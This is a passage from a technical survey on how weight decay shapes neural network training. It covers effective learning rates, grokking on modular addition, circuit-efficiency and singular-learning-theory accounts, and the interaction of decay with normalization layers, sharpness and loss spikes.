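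To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained models without decay but adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm, η/‖wₜ‖, changed over training as it did in the runs with decay. With 32-bit numbers, the loss then matched those runs throughout training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits, the runs without decay diverged partway through, so decay was still useful for keeping training stable. An ordinary L2 penalty lowered the training loss in the same way as AdamW's decay, and SGD with momentum showed a similar improvement.

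D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay has no regularizing effect in one-pass training, but results from Han and colleagues suggest a qualification. In their OLMo-2 models, also trained in a single pass, the gap between validation loss and the finished model's average loss on its training data narrowed steadily as decay increased. This trend is compatible with a small gap in another study, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that decay has no regularizing effect at all.

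The effective learning rate also may not explain the loss of rank. Two language models can follow the same loss curve with different weights, and changing the learning rate does not introduce the force that balances the factors of an attention product. If the nuclear-norm account is right, a run without decay should keep a higher attention rank than a run with decay that follows the same loss curve. Measuring the singular values in both runs would show how much of the change in rank comes from decay itself and how much from the larger effective steps.

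## Weight decay and the choice between memorizing and general solutions

In the language models above, moderate changes in weight decay altered the loss by only a few percent, and it was hard to tell how the networks' computations differed. The effect of decay on the learned function is clearer in small arithmetic tasks. A network can memorize the training examples or learn the rule behind them, and in many experiments the amount of decay determines which it does.

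### Two algorithms for modular addition

The most common task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is usually prime, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 possible pairs, and researchers usually train on 30% to 50% of them and test on the rest. A network that only memorizes the training answers does no better than chance on the test pairs, about 1%, while one that has learned the rule answers every pair correctly.

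The rule that small networks learn is often trigonometric. Neel Nanda and colleagues identified it in 2023 by analyzing a one-layer transformer. The network represents each number a by an angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where the whole number k is a frequency. It adds the angles of a and b with the identity

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and the matching identity for the sine. The score for a candidate answer c is cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which equals 1 for the correct remainder and is smaller for every other number. With one frequency and p = 97, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so networks combine several frequencies to separate them from the right one.

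Networks often memorize their training data first and learn the general rule much later, a delay that Power and colleagues named grokking in 2022. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with weight decay of 1.0. Every run fitted its training pairs within 250 steps. In 29 of them, test accuracy reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Training accuracy was already perfect by then, so the training data alone did not force the change.

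### Why decay favors the cheaper solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that weight decay drives the switch. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform one identifiable task on its own. Suppose a network contains a memorizing circuit and a general circuit, and its output scores are the sum of theirs. Higher scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss but require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm.

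A short calculation shows why decay can remove the less efficient circuit altogether. In a simple network with D layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^D. If a circuit needs a squared norm of P to give the correct answer a lead of 1, it needs P s^(2/D) for a lead of s. When the general circuit contributes a lead of s_G and the memorizing circuit s_M, the total squared norm is

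P_G s_G^(2/D) + P_M s_M^(2/D), with s_G + s_M = s.

For two layers the exponent is 1, so the penalty is smallest when the circuit with the smaller P supplies the whole lead. The same holds for more layers. Decay removed weak singular values in the matrix products discussed earlier for the same reason. With a single layer, however, the penalty is smallest when both circuits contribute, each in inverse proportion to its P.

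A lookup table has to store every new training pair, so P_M grows with the dataset, while the same trigonometric circuit works for any number of pairs. If, for illustration, memorizing adds 0.1 per pair to the weight-decay penalty and the general circuit adds 100 in total, the two penalties are equal at 1,000 pairs. The general circuit has the smaller penalty only above this critical dataset size. Stronger decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it should speed up the switch without changing the critical size.

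The argument also depends on the general circuit being slower to learn. Each entry in a lookup table lowers the training loss by itself, whereas the parts of the trigonometric circuit help little until they work together, so a network memorizes first. If the dataset is above the critical size, weight decay then shifts the scores from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. To measure how efficient memorizing is, they trained networks on random labels, for which no general rule exists. Memorizing became less efficient as the dataset grew, but the general solution did not. They then took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on fewer examples. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell back to a low level, a reversal they called ungrokking. This critical size hardly depended on the strength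 of weight decay. Near it, some networks generalized late but only partially.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results because the network had already learned the general circuit, so a failure to discover it cannot explain the loss of accuracy. The experiments are weaker evidence about larger tasks, which may not involve a choice between two clearly separate circuits.

A threshold in the amount of data also appears in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), which trained a tiny transformer to compute (ab + cd) mod 10. None of five runs generalized when trained on 10% of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all five did with 40%. For the same formula modulo 7, all three runs generalized with 10%. These results fit the idea of a critical dataset size, but the failed runs may simply have had too few examples to determine the rule. The study did not compare the weight norms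 of the memorizing and general solutions, so its results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### How much decay, and for how long

Ootani also varied weight decay directly, using a model with 11,856 parameters and the task of addition modulo 10. The model trained on 80 of the 100 pairs and was tested on the other 20. A run counted as generalizing if its test accuracy reached 70%. Without weight decay, 20% of runs generalized, compared with 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

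The study lists ten runs for each value, but ten runs cannot give 27%. That figure matches a larger experiment at the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs generalized, compared with 86 of 100 in another experiment at 0.1. The improvement from 0.01 to 0.1 is therefore well supported, but the difference between 0 and 0.01 could be due to chance. The runs that generalized did so soon after fitting the training data, so the sweep shows more about how often the network learned the rule than about how long it took.

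Single runs are unreliable in this setting. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which affects the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. This changed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds, although the overall rate stayed close to 25%. Comparing one run with weight decay to one without could therefore easily give the wrong answer.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay in a larger experiment, in which transformers with about 303,000 parameters learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time. Xu trained three networks at each of six decay values, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and half of the pairs as training data. Every network with decay generalized on both tasks, but none without it did in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. Adding a third task gave the same result. The table shows the average number of steps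 the two-task networks took to reach 90% test accuracy on addition, and the product of that number, the learning rate η and the decay μ.

| Decay μ | Steps to generalize | Steps × ημ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | not reached | – |

The last column is nearly constant for weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, although the number of steps varies sixfold. A product of 9 means that decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about 8,000. The networks appear to need a certain total amount of decay, however quickly it accumulates. With weight decay of 1.0, they took longer than this rule predicts.

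*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same relationship over a much wider range. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, using an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates (η) and weight decay values (μ). At weak decay, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing lay at a constant value of the product ημ. Among the networks that generalized, the number of steps before test accuracy began to rise was inversely proportional to ημ. A 42 × 45 grid of one-block transformers had a similar boundary and the same scaling.

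Their explanation concerns the small error that decay leaves after the network has fitted its training data. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly a small change in the weights can change the network's outputs. Let Λ be the strength of this response along one direction of the output, such as a cosine wave that the addition rule needs. With squared loss, a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² and suitable units, the fraction of the target left unfitted in that direction is

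Dμ/(Λ + Dμ).

If Λ is nine times Dμ, a tenth of the target remains unfitted, and if the two are equal, half remains. The error is thus largest along directions to which the network responds weakly. For a network with two layers, Pracher and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the strength Λ after the initial fit:

dΛ/dt = 2μ[ay/(Λ + 2μ) − Λ].

Here y is the size of the target in that direction, and a measures how much the remaining error strengthens the response. Every term on the right is multiplied by μ, and t is the learning rate η times the number of steps. When decay is weak, strengthening the rule therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ημ). Setting the right side to zero gives the final strength, √(μ² + ay) − μ, which decreases as μ grows. If μ is too large, the strength never reaches the level needed to answer new pairs correctly, and if μ is larger still, the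 network cannot fit the training data either.

The derivation treats one direction at a time and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. Pracher and colleagues also fitted the constants in their boundary curves to the observed boundaries, so the experiment tests the shape of the curves but not the amount of kernel growth. They point out that some linear models, which learn no new features, also generalize after a time proportional to 1/(ημ), so the timing alone cannot confirm their mechanism.

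This relationship makes any minimum decay depend on the length of training. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated a threshold of 0.016 from 210 runs of a transformer with 0.82 million parameters on addition modulo 97. As decay rose 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0, the time to generalize fell 13-fold, from 1,090 to 83 passes through the data, which is somewhat less than inverse proportion would give. At a decay of 10, training failed and all the attention heads had identical patterns. Other architectures had thresholds from 0.014 to 0.051 on the same task. A transformer with 85 million parameters failed at a decay of 1.0, where the small one generalized reliably.

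Training time may also explain why Mehendale and Chopra's results appear to conflict with Xu's. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers failed to generalize at decay values of 0.1 and 0.3, where Xu's succeeded, but they were trained for only 25,000 steps. At a decay of 1.0, they needed between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to generalize. If this time is inversely proportional to decay, they would have needed about 22,000 to 70,000 steps at 0.3 and at least 65,000 at 0.1. Most of the runs would then have ended too early, even if the weaker decay was sufficient for generalization.

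### The learning coefficient during grokking

Singular learning theory compares the memorizing and general solutions by their degeneracy, measured by λ, instead of their weight norm. At equal loss, their free energies differ by the difference in λ times log n, where n is the number of training examples. A weight penalty with a fixed coefficient μ adds nμ times the difference in squared norm, which can be much larger. With 3,000 examples and μ = 0.001, a difference of 10 in λ contributes about 80, while a difference of 100 in squared norm contributes 300. With weight decay, the preferred solution may therefore be the less degenerate one.

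*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a higher λ to a general region with a lower one. The paper does not use the theory to predict when this move happens. The free energy formula describes what changes as the amount of data grows, but the dataset stays fixed during grokking.

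They derived λ for a two-layer network whose K hidden units square their inputs. In modular addition, each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so each unit's 3p weights provide only 3p − 1 independent ways to change the function. For a typical solution of a network that is not too wide, this gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2. To model early memorization, they assumed that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. λ is then at most pK/2.

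These formulas do not by themselves show that the general solution is more degenerate. Cullen and colleagues' main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, for which the general formula gives 80,896 and the memorizing bound is 27,136. The general solution therefore has the lower value only if it uses no more than about a third of the hidden units. They acknowledge that a trained network may effectively use fewer units than it has, which would lower λ. But the memorizing formula also excludes the input weights, so the two values do not cover changes to the same weights. The final LLC estimates increased linearly with p and K, as the general formula predicts, but a network that used a constant fraction of its units would show the same growth.

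Their measurements support their account better. They trained networks from 100 random seeds with a weight decay of 0.00001 and estimated the LLC using only the training data. The average estimate peaked before test accuracy jumped, but most of its decline came while accuracy was rising and after it had leveled off. Averaging over many seeds can hide the order of events within a single run. The trace of the Hessian followed the LLC until the network had generalized, then rose while the LLC kept falling, so the solution became both sharper and more degenerate in this last stage.

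The change in free energy does little to help predict the delay. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. He estimated the LLC before and after the transition and tested whether the delay depended exponentially on the change in free energy. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a separate test on sine waves, a wide memorizing network had a lower LLC than a simple model built from the correct waves. This shows that a low LLC does not identify a general rule, though it is not a counterexample to the theory because the two models had different architectures.

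### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without any weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove this for a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One input equals εy, where ε is small, and the other d inputs are random noise unrelated to the label. The model computes

f(x) = uvx₁ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

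where x₁ is the useful input and z₁ to z_d are the noise. It can memorize by using accidental correlations between the noise and the training labels. The general solution sets all the noise weights to zero and makes θ = εuv equal to 1.

One of their experiments used 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01. The noise weights learn quickly and fit most of the training labels, but with fewer noise inputs than examples they leave about 10% of the squared error. This error drives the slow growth of θ, which without decay approximately follows

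dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ).

The time scale is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 500, much longer than that of most of the initial fit. As θ approaches 1, the noise weights shrink because they have less error left to fit, and test accuracy rises. A smaller starting value of θ makes the delay longer. If there are more noise inputs than examples, memorization removes all the error and θ stops growing, so the model does not generalize.

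Decay makes generalization harder in this model. With a penalty of μ/2 times the squared norm, θ ends near 1 − 1,000μ for the values above. A test accuracy of 95% requires θ to reach about 0.83, so any decay above roughly 0.00017 prevents the model from reaching that accuracy, and weaker decay increases the delay. This fits the efficiency argument, because decay favors the solution with the smaller norm. The useful input is so weak that the general solution needs u = v = 10, which gives it a squared norm of 200, while the memorizing weights have a squared norm of about 9.

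Mehendale and Chopra found that a real network can also generalize without weight decay. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 using squared loss. It reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without decay and 13,400 steps with a decay of 0.1. The network began to generalize before it had finished memorizing the training data. Its training accuracy was about 98% at step 8,000 and reached 100% only during the transition to generalization.

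These cases suggest that networks need some remaining training error to learn the rule, and that decay is one way to preserve it. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the noise inputs cannot remove all the error, so no decay is necessary. Xu's transformers could fit their training data completely, and they generalized only with decay. Low numerical precision can make generalizing without decay even harder. Ootani reports that Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that without regularization, the output scores can grow until rounding errors in the softmax function stop further learning. A more stable version of the function let the networks grok. The need for remaining training error would explain most of these results, but no experiment here varied that error independently of decay.

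Weight decay's bias toward low-rank matrices is a less likely cause of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tracked effective rank, a measure of how many singular directions a matrix uses substantially. In their transformers, it fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. They then limited the rank of some matrices from the start of training. They compared these networks with full-rank networks that had the same factored form, to separate the effect of rank from that of factoring. Limiting the rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden layer never made the networks generalize sooner on average. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix, which represents the input numbers, prevented 15 of 20 runs from generalizing.

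### Losing the general solution later

A network can learn the general rule and later lose it. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak. They also trained a transformer on modular addition for much longer than usual, and its average test accuracy dropped from 97% to 68%.

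This collapse differs from ungrokking because the training data stayed the same. Prakash and Martin found a few extremely large weights in the collapsed digit network, and some of its weight patterns had come to look like individual digits. The optimizer may contribute to this growth. Adam divides each update by √v + κ, where √v estimates the gradient's size and κ is a constant. Late in training, √v can fall below κ, and each step is then roughly the gradient times η/κ, where η is the learning rate. This ratio was 100,000 in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments. They found that the largest singular value of one weight matrix grew from 111 to 261 without weight decay, but only to 203 with a decay of 0.01. Their networks kept generalizing, so this growth does not always cause a collapse.

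Decay does not reliably prevent networks from losing the general rule late in training either. Verma continued 20 runs for 20,000 passes through the data, five at each of four decay values. All five networks still generalized at a decay of 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. Five runs per value are too few to show that stronger decay increases the risk.

### When the general solution comes first

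In-context learning can reverse the order seen in grokking. A language model learns in context when it uses examples in its input to perform a task, without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers sequences of labeled images followed by an image to classify. The networks could copy the label of a matching image in the sequence or memorize the label of each image class in their weights. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed the labels in test sequences so that only copying gave the right answer.

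The networks first learned to use the sequence, then gradually lost this ability and relied on memorized labels, while training loss continued to fall. L2 regularization made in-context learning last longer, and Singh and colleagues suggested it as a possible alternative to stopping training early. The efficiency argument offers one explanation, since a copying circuit works for any number of classes, while memorized labels take up more of the weights as that number grows. However, memorized labels may allow a lower training loss in this task, in which case decay has to outweigh that advantage to preserve in-context learning.

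Later work suggests that one strategy can help a competing one develop. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the final strategy was a hybrid, which used memorized information but still depended on the labels in the sequence. They also found a training setup in which in-context learning persisted. The hybrid and in-context learning shared parts of their circuits, and the hybrid's slow development helped in-context learning emerge. A penalty that suppressed the memorizing strategy from the start could therefore also interfere with the general one.

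A similar change occurs when transformers learn linear regression from examples in their input. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained networks on a limited set of regression tasks. When the number of tasks was intermediate, the networks first used a general method close to ridge regression, which also works on new tasks, and later specialized in the training tasks. The specialized solution had a higher estimated LLC, so it was less degenerate than the general one, but training moved toward it because it had a lower loss on the training tasks.

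## Normalization layers and the size of the weights

In the arithmetic tasks, weight decay favored the general solution because that solution needed smaller weights to produce the same output scores. A normalization layer removes this advantage for the weights that feed into it, because it divides out the size of the signals they produce. Decay still affects the training of these weights by determining how far each step changes their direction.

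### Which weights lose their scale

A neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results to get z = w·x. Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, replaces z with

y = a(z − m)/√(s² + κ) + b,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of z over the examples in the current batch, a and b are trained numbers, and κ is a tiny constant. LayerNorm, common in transformers, works on one example at a time. For a layer with k neurons, it computes

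yᵢ = aᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)/√(v + κ) + bᵢ,

where z̄ and v are the mean and variance of the k values z₁ to z_k. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean:

yᵢ = aᵢzᵢ/√((z₁² + … + z_k²)/k + κ).

Multiplying w by a positive number c also multiplies z, m and s by c, so y stays the same apart from the effect of κ. Batch normalization therefore makes each neuron's incoming weights separately scale-invariant. LayerNorm and RMSNorm make only the layer as a whole scale-invariant, because doubling one neuron's weights changes the size of its output relative to the others. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) point out this difference in *Rotational Equilibrium*. The numbers a and b are not scale-invariant, and neither is an output layer with no normalization after it. In most transformers, a single matrix is only approximately scale-invariant, because other signals combine with its output before the next normalization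 layer.

### The degeneracy that scale invariance adds

If the loss rises quadratically as the direction of a scale-invariant group of d weights moves away from that of a minimum w*, the minima near w* form a line along which only the length of w changes. The loss curves in the other d − 1 directions. Both bounds on λ from the first section then equal (d − 1)/2, so λ = (d − 1)/2 exactly. The region with loss below ε is a narrow cone around the line, with a width proportional to √ε in each of the d − 1 directions across it.

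Each scale-invariant group thus lowers λ by 1/2. A ResNet18 has 4,800 channels (an image network's counterpart to neurons), each followed by batch normalization, so the total reduction is 2,400. This is small compared with half the number of weights, which is about 5.6 million. With LayerNorm, the reduction would be 1/2 per layer rather than per channel.

This degeneracy lowers the free energy of every solution the network could learn by the same amount, (1/2) log n per group. The differences in free energy between solutions do not change, so the degeneracy alone gives a Bayesian learner no reason to prefer one function to another.

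LayerNorm also affects the weight matrix that comes after it. Before the multiplication by aᵢ, its outputs sum to zero, so adding the same number to every incoming weight of a neuron in the next layer changes nothing. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) proves that this lowers the λ of the next matrix by half its number of neurons. For 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the reduction is 1,536 out of about 1.18 million, and it too is the same for every function. RMSNorm causes no such reduction, because its outputs lie on a sphere and vary in every direction. The proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss, and Chun conjectures that the result extends to deep networks.

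### Sharpness without a change in function

Scale invariance means that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides once and then twice with respect to w gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and ∇²L(cw) = ∇²L(w)/c².

Halving the weights doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature without changing the function the network computes. Scaling up the weights can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily flat.

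Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection for ReLU networks without normalization in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α doesn't change the function. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large, starting from any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. The two-weight network described earlier is a simple case, since its sharpness varies along a curve of minima that all give the same function. Dinh and colleagues also proved that the region of nearly constant loss around such a minimum has infinite volume, so this volume cannot distinguish minima. The definition of λ avoids this problem because it uses only a small ball around the solution.

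Sharpness therefore cannot determine how well a network generalizes. It could still be informative for comparing networks whose weights are similar in size, for example because they were trained the same way.

Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, use spherical sharpness instead. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling the weights to length 1:

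S = λ_max(∇²L(w/‖w‖)) = ‖w‖² λ_max(∇²L(w)),

where λ_max denotes the largest eigenvalue and is unrelated to the learning coefficient. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves S unchanged.

This correction is incomplete when a network has several scale-invariant groups of weights. Suppose two groups each have length 1 and the sharpest direction lies in one of them. Shrinking that group tenfold multiplies its curvature by 100, but reduces ‖w‖² only from 2 to 1.01. Their product, S, therefore rises about fiftyfold even though the network computes the same function. Correcting for each group's scale separately would avoid this.

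Other measures also have limits. Adaptive sharpness measures changes relative to the size of each weight. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), it is unaffected by the rescalings that batch normalization allows, but it falls toward zero as a classifier becomes more confident. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions. The exact measure is invariant to rescaling, but the approximation used in the paper's experiments changes somewhat, though much less than ordinary sharpness. According to *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), a useful measure must be invariant, but invariance does not guarantee that it predicts generalization.

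Rescaling does not change λ, but it can change an estimate of it. Furman and Lau rescaled the layers of ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimates stayed the same, provided the sampler adapted its steps to each weight. In the ResNet18 experiments, stronger decay went with a lower estimated LLC. The shrinking of the weights is unlikely to explain this, because it increases curvature, which by itself should raise the estimate when the spring has a fixed strength.

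### The balance between growth and decay

Weight decay affects a scale-invariant weight vector by changing the training steps, not by changing which direction has the lowest loss. The loss with an L2 penalty has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always lowers the penalty without changing the original loss.

Write a step of gradient descent as w′ = (1 − ημ)w − ηg, where g is the gradient. This corresponds to a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖². Changing the length of w does not change the loss, so g is perpendicular to w, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

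‖w′‖² = (1 − ημ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The gradient always lengthens the weights and decay always shortens them. The two effects cancel when 2μ‖w‖² ≈ η‖g‖², leaving out a tiny term in μ². The gradient at length ‖w‖ is g̃/‖w‖, where g̃ is the gradient at length 1. The balance is therefore at

‖w‖⁴ ≈ η‖g̃‖²/(2μ).

Each step turns the weights by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, which equals √(2ημ) at this length. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues derived the same rate in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019).

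Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier with learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay μ = 0.0001. For these settings, the predicted ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ is 0.045 and the predicted rotation is 0.0045 radians, about a quarter of a degree, per step. The layers began with different ratios but soon settled near the predicted one. If ‖g̃‖ is 1, the weights settle at a length of 4.7. Quadrupling the weight decay would shorten them to 3.3 and double the rotation to about half a degree per step.

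Weight decay thus sets an effective learning rate, as it did in the language models discussed earlier. For plain gradient descent, this rate is η/‖w‖², because longer weight vectors also have smaller gradients. Once decay balances the growth caused by gradient updates, how far the weights rotate at each step depends only on ημ. If the gradients are mostly noise, the overlap between the current direction and an earlier one shrinks by the fraction ημ at each step. In Defazio's example, this overlap would take 100,000 steps to fall to about 37%.

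Chiley and colleagues conclude that decay has no regularizing effect in such networks and only corrects the growth of the weights. That is true of the penalty, but the effective learning rate can still influence which solution training reaches. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, show this for SGD whose noise is equally strong in every direction along the sphere. After long training, the probability of a direction is proportional to exp(−L/T), with the temperature

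T = √(ημσ²/(2(d − 1))),

where σ² is the strength of the noise in each direction. This has the form of the Bayesian posterior, with 1/T in place of the number of data points n. Stronger decay raises the temperature, which acts like having less data and gives more weight to degenerate solutions.

In the earlier example of two solutions, the more degenerate one was preferred below about n = 31,000. Here it would be preferred at temperatures above about 1/31,000. Quadrupling the decay doubles the temperature, so raising the temperature from 1/40,000 to 1/20,000 this way would switch the preferred solution. Real batch noise is not equal in all directions, so this calculation shows a possible effect of decay but does not predict its size.

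The optimizer also affects how fast each layer's weights rotate once the effects of weight decay and gradient updates balance. Kosson and colleagues model the gradients as pure noise and find that under AdamW, this rate does not depend on the size of the gradient, so all layers rotate at the same rate. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the rate depends on the gradient, so some layers rotate faster than others. Their experiments suggest that this difference accounts for part of AdamW's advantage.

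In normalized layers, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, ‖g‖/‖w‖, tends toward √(2μ/η), where μ is the weight decay coefficient and η is the learning rate. The ratio therefore rises as a schedule lowers η toward zero. Defazio uses this to explain why gradients often grow near the end of training. Lowering the decay of normalized layers in proportion to η removed this late increase in ResNet-50.

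### A balance that does not settle

The calculation above treats ‖g̃‖ as constant, which is reasonable when noise from random batches dominates the gradient. If each step uses the whole dataset and the network can fit it exactly, the gradient vanishes at a minimum and nothing there opposes decay. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, analyze this case with an exact rule for the effective learning rate, defined as η̃ = η/((1 − ημ)‖w‖²). With constant η and μ, it changes at each step to

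η̃′ = η̃/((1 − ημ)²(1 + η̃²‖g̃‖²)).

Decay raises the rate through the first factor in the denominator, and the gradient lowers it through the second.

They solve a linear regression problem with a normalized output, where the loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w and the correct direction. At equilibrium, the weights jump back and forth across the correct direction. With ημ = 0.00001, each jump is again about a quarter of a degree.

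This balance is unstable, and small deviations grow by a factor of about 1 + ημ/2 per step. At the same value of ημ, a deviation takes some 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the instability could go unnoticed in a short run. At ημ = 0.025, the value in their image-classification experiments, the same growth takes 83 steps, and the effective learning rate then keeps rising and falling.

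### How normalization and decay can reduce sharpness

Lyu and colleagues found that such oscillations can push a network toward lower spherical sharpness. Their argument starts from the limit on how much curvature gradient descent can have and remain stable. For a loss of hx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so if the curvature h exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. For scale-invariant weights, this limit is η̃S = 2, which is nearly the same as an ordinary sharpness of 2/η. Researchers call training close to this limit the edge of stability.

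Near a minimum the gradient is small, so decay shortens the weights and η̃ rises until it reaches the limit. The direction of the weights then jumps back and forth across the valley of minima. At a distance h from the valley floor, the loss is about Sh²/2, which is lower where S is smaller, so each step also moves the weights slightly along the valley toward lower S. These small movements have the same direction on both sides of the valley, so they add up, while the jumps across it cancel. Larger jumps also produce larger gradients, which lengthen the weights and reduce η̃. The jumps then shrink, decay shortens the weights again, and the cycle repeats.

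Lyu and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights approximately follows a path of decreasing S along the valley. Where log S has a gentle slope, each step moves the weights by about ημ/2 times that slope. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Training uses the whole dataset at each step, and ημ is very small.
- All the weights are scale-invariant, and the loss has four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU.
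- The minima form a smooth set, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it.
- The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is unique.
- Training starts close to a minimum, with a small random displacement.

For linear regression with batch normalization and more inputs than examples, many linear functions fit the data exactly, and the path ends at the one with the smallest coefficients. Ordinary weight decay favors the same function in a network without normalization, although with batch normalization the penalty itself does not favor any function over another. In an experiment with 40 inputs and 20 examples, the change in geometry also improved the learned function, with test loss falling from 0.26 to 0.16 after the network already fitted the training data almost perfectly.

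In their largest experiment, they trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005. They modified the network to make it smooth and fully scale-invariant. It classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. The training loss then spiked and recovered within a few hundred steps, and test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%. Without decay, test accuracy stopped at 66.4%, and without normalization it was below 57%.

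Most of the improvement, 12.3 of 15.2 percentage points, came after training became unstable. The theorem describes small oscillations near a valley, not a large spike, so it can explain at most the smaller, earlier gain. Even before the spike, the oscillations did not follow the predicted cycle. Lyu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to practical values of η and μ being too large for the theory.

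Further tests on 2,000 of the images support the role of ημ. With η fixed, the best test accuracy within 400,000 steps was 48.9% without decay, 51.1% at μ = 0.00005, 52.5% at 0.0001 and 55.1% at 0.0005. When η varied from 0.00001 to 10 and μ was adjusted to keep ημ constant, accuracy stayed between 52.7% and 54.6%. These results show that decay improves generalization in this setting, but not that lower spherical sharpness is the reason, because decay also changes the effective learning rate.

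### Loss spikes under strong decay

Strong decay can also destabilize training. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens at decay values of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, at several decay values. Stronger decay caused more frequent loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) in both models.

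Their explanation is that decay makes the scale-invariant weights too short. A group with spherical sharpness S has an ordinary sharpness of S/‖w‖², which exceeds the stability limit of 2/η when its length falls below

‖w‖ = √(ηS/2).

A spike also requires the gradient to point in a direction of high curvature, so Li and colleagues predict spikes with a similar formula that uses the curvature along the gradient. In 100 runs per setting on small networks, the weights had crossed the boundary given by this formula before 606 of 615 instabilities. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because crossing the boundary is equivalent to the curvature along the gradient exceeding 2/η, the condition for a step to raise the loss in a second-order approximation. Li and colleagues also filtered out brief crossings, which makes false alarms less likely.

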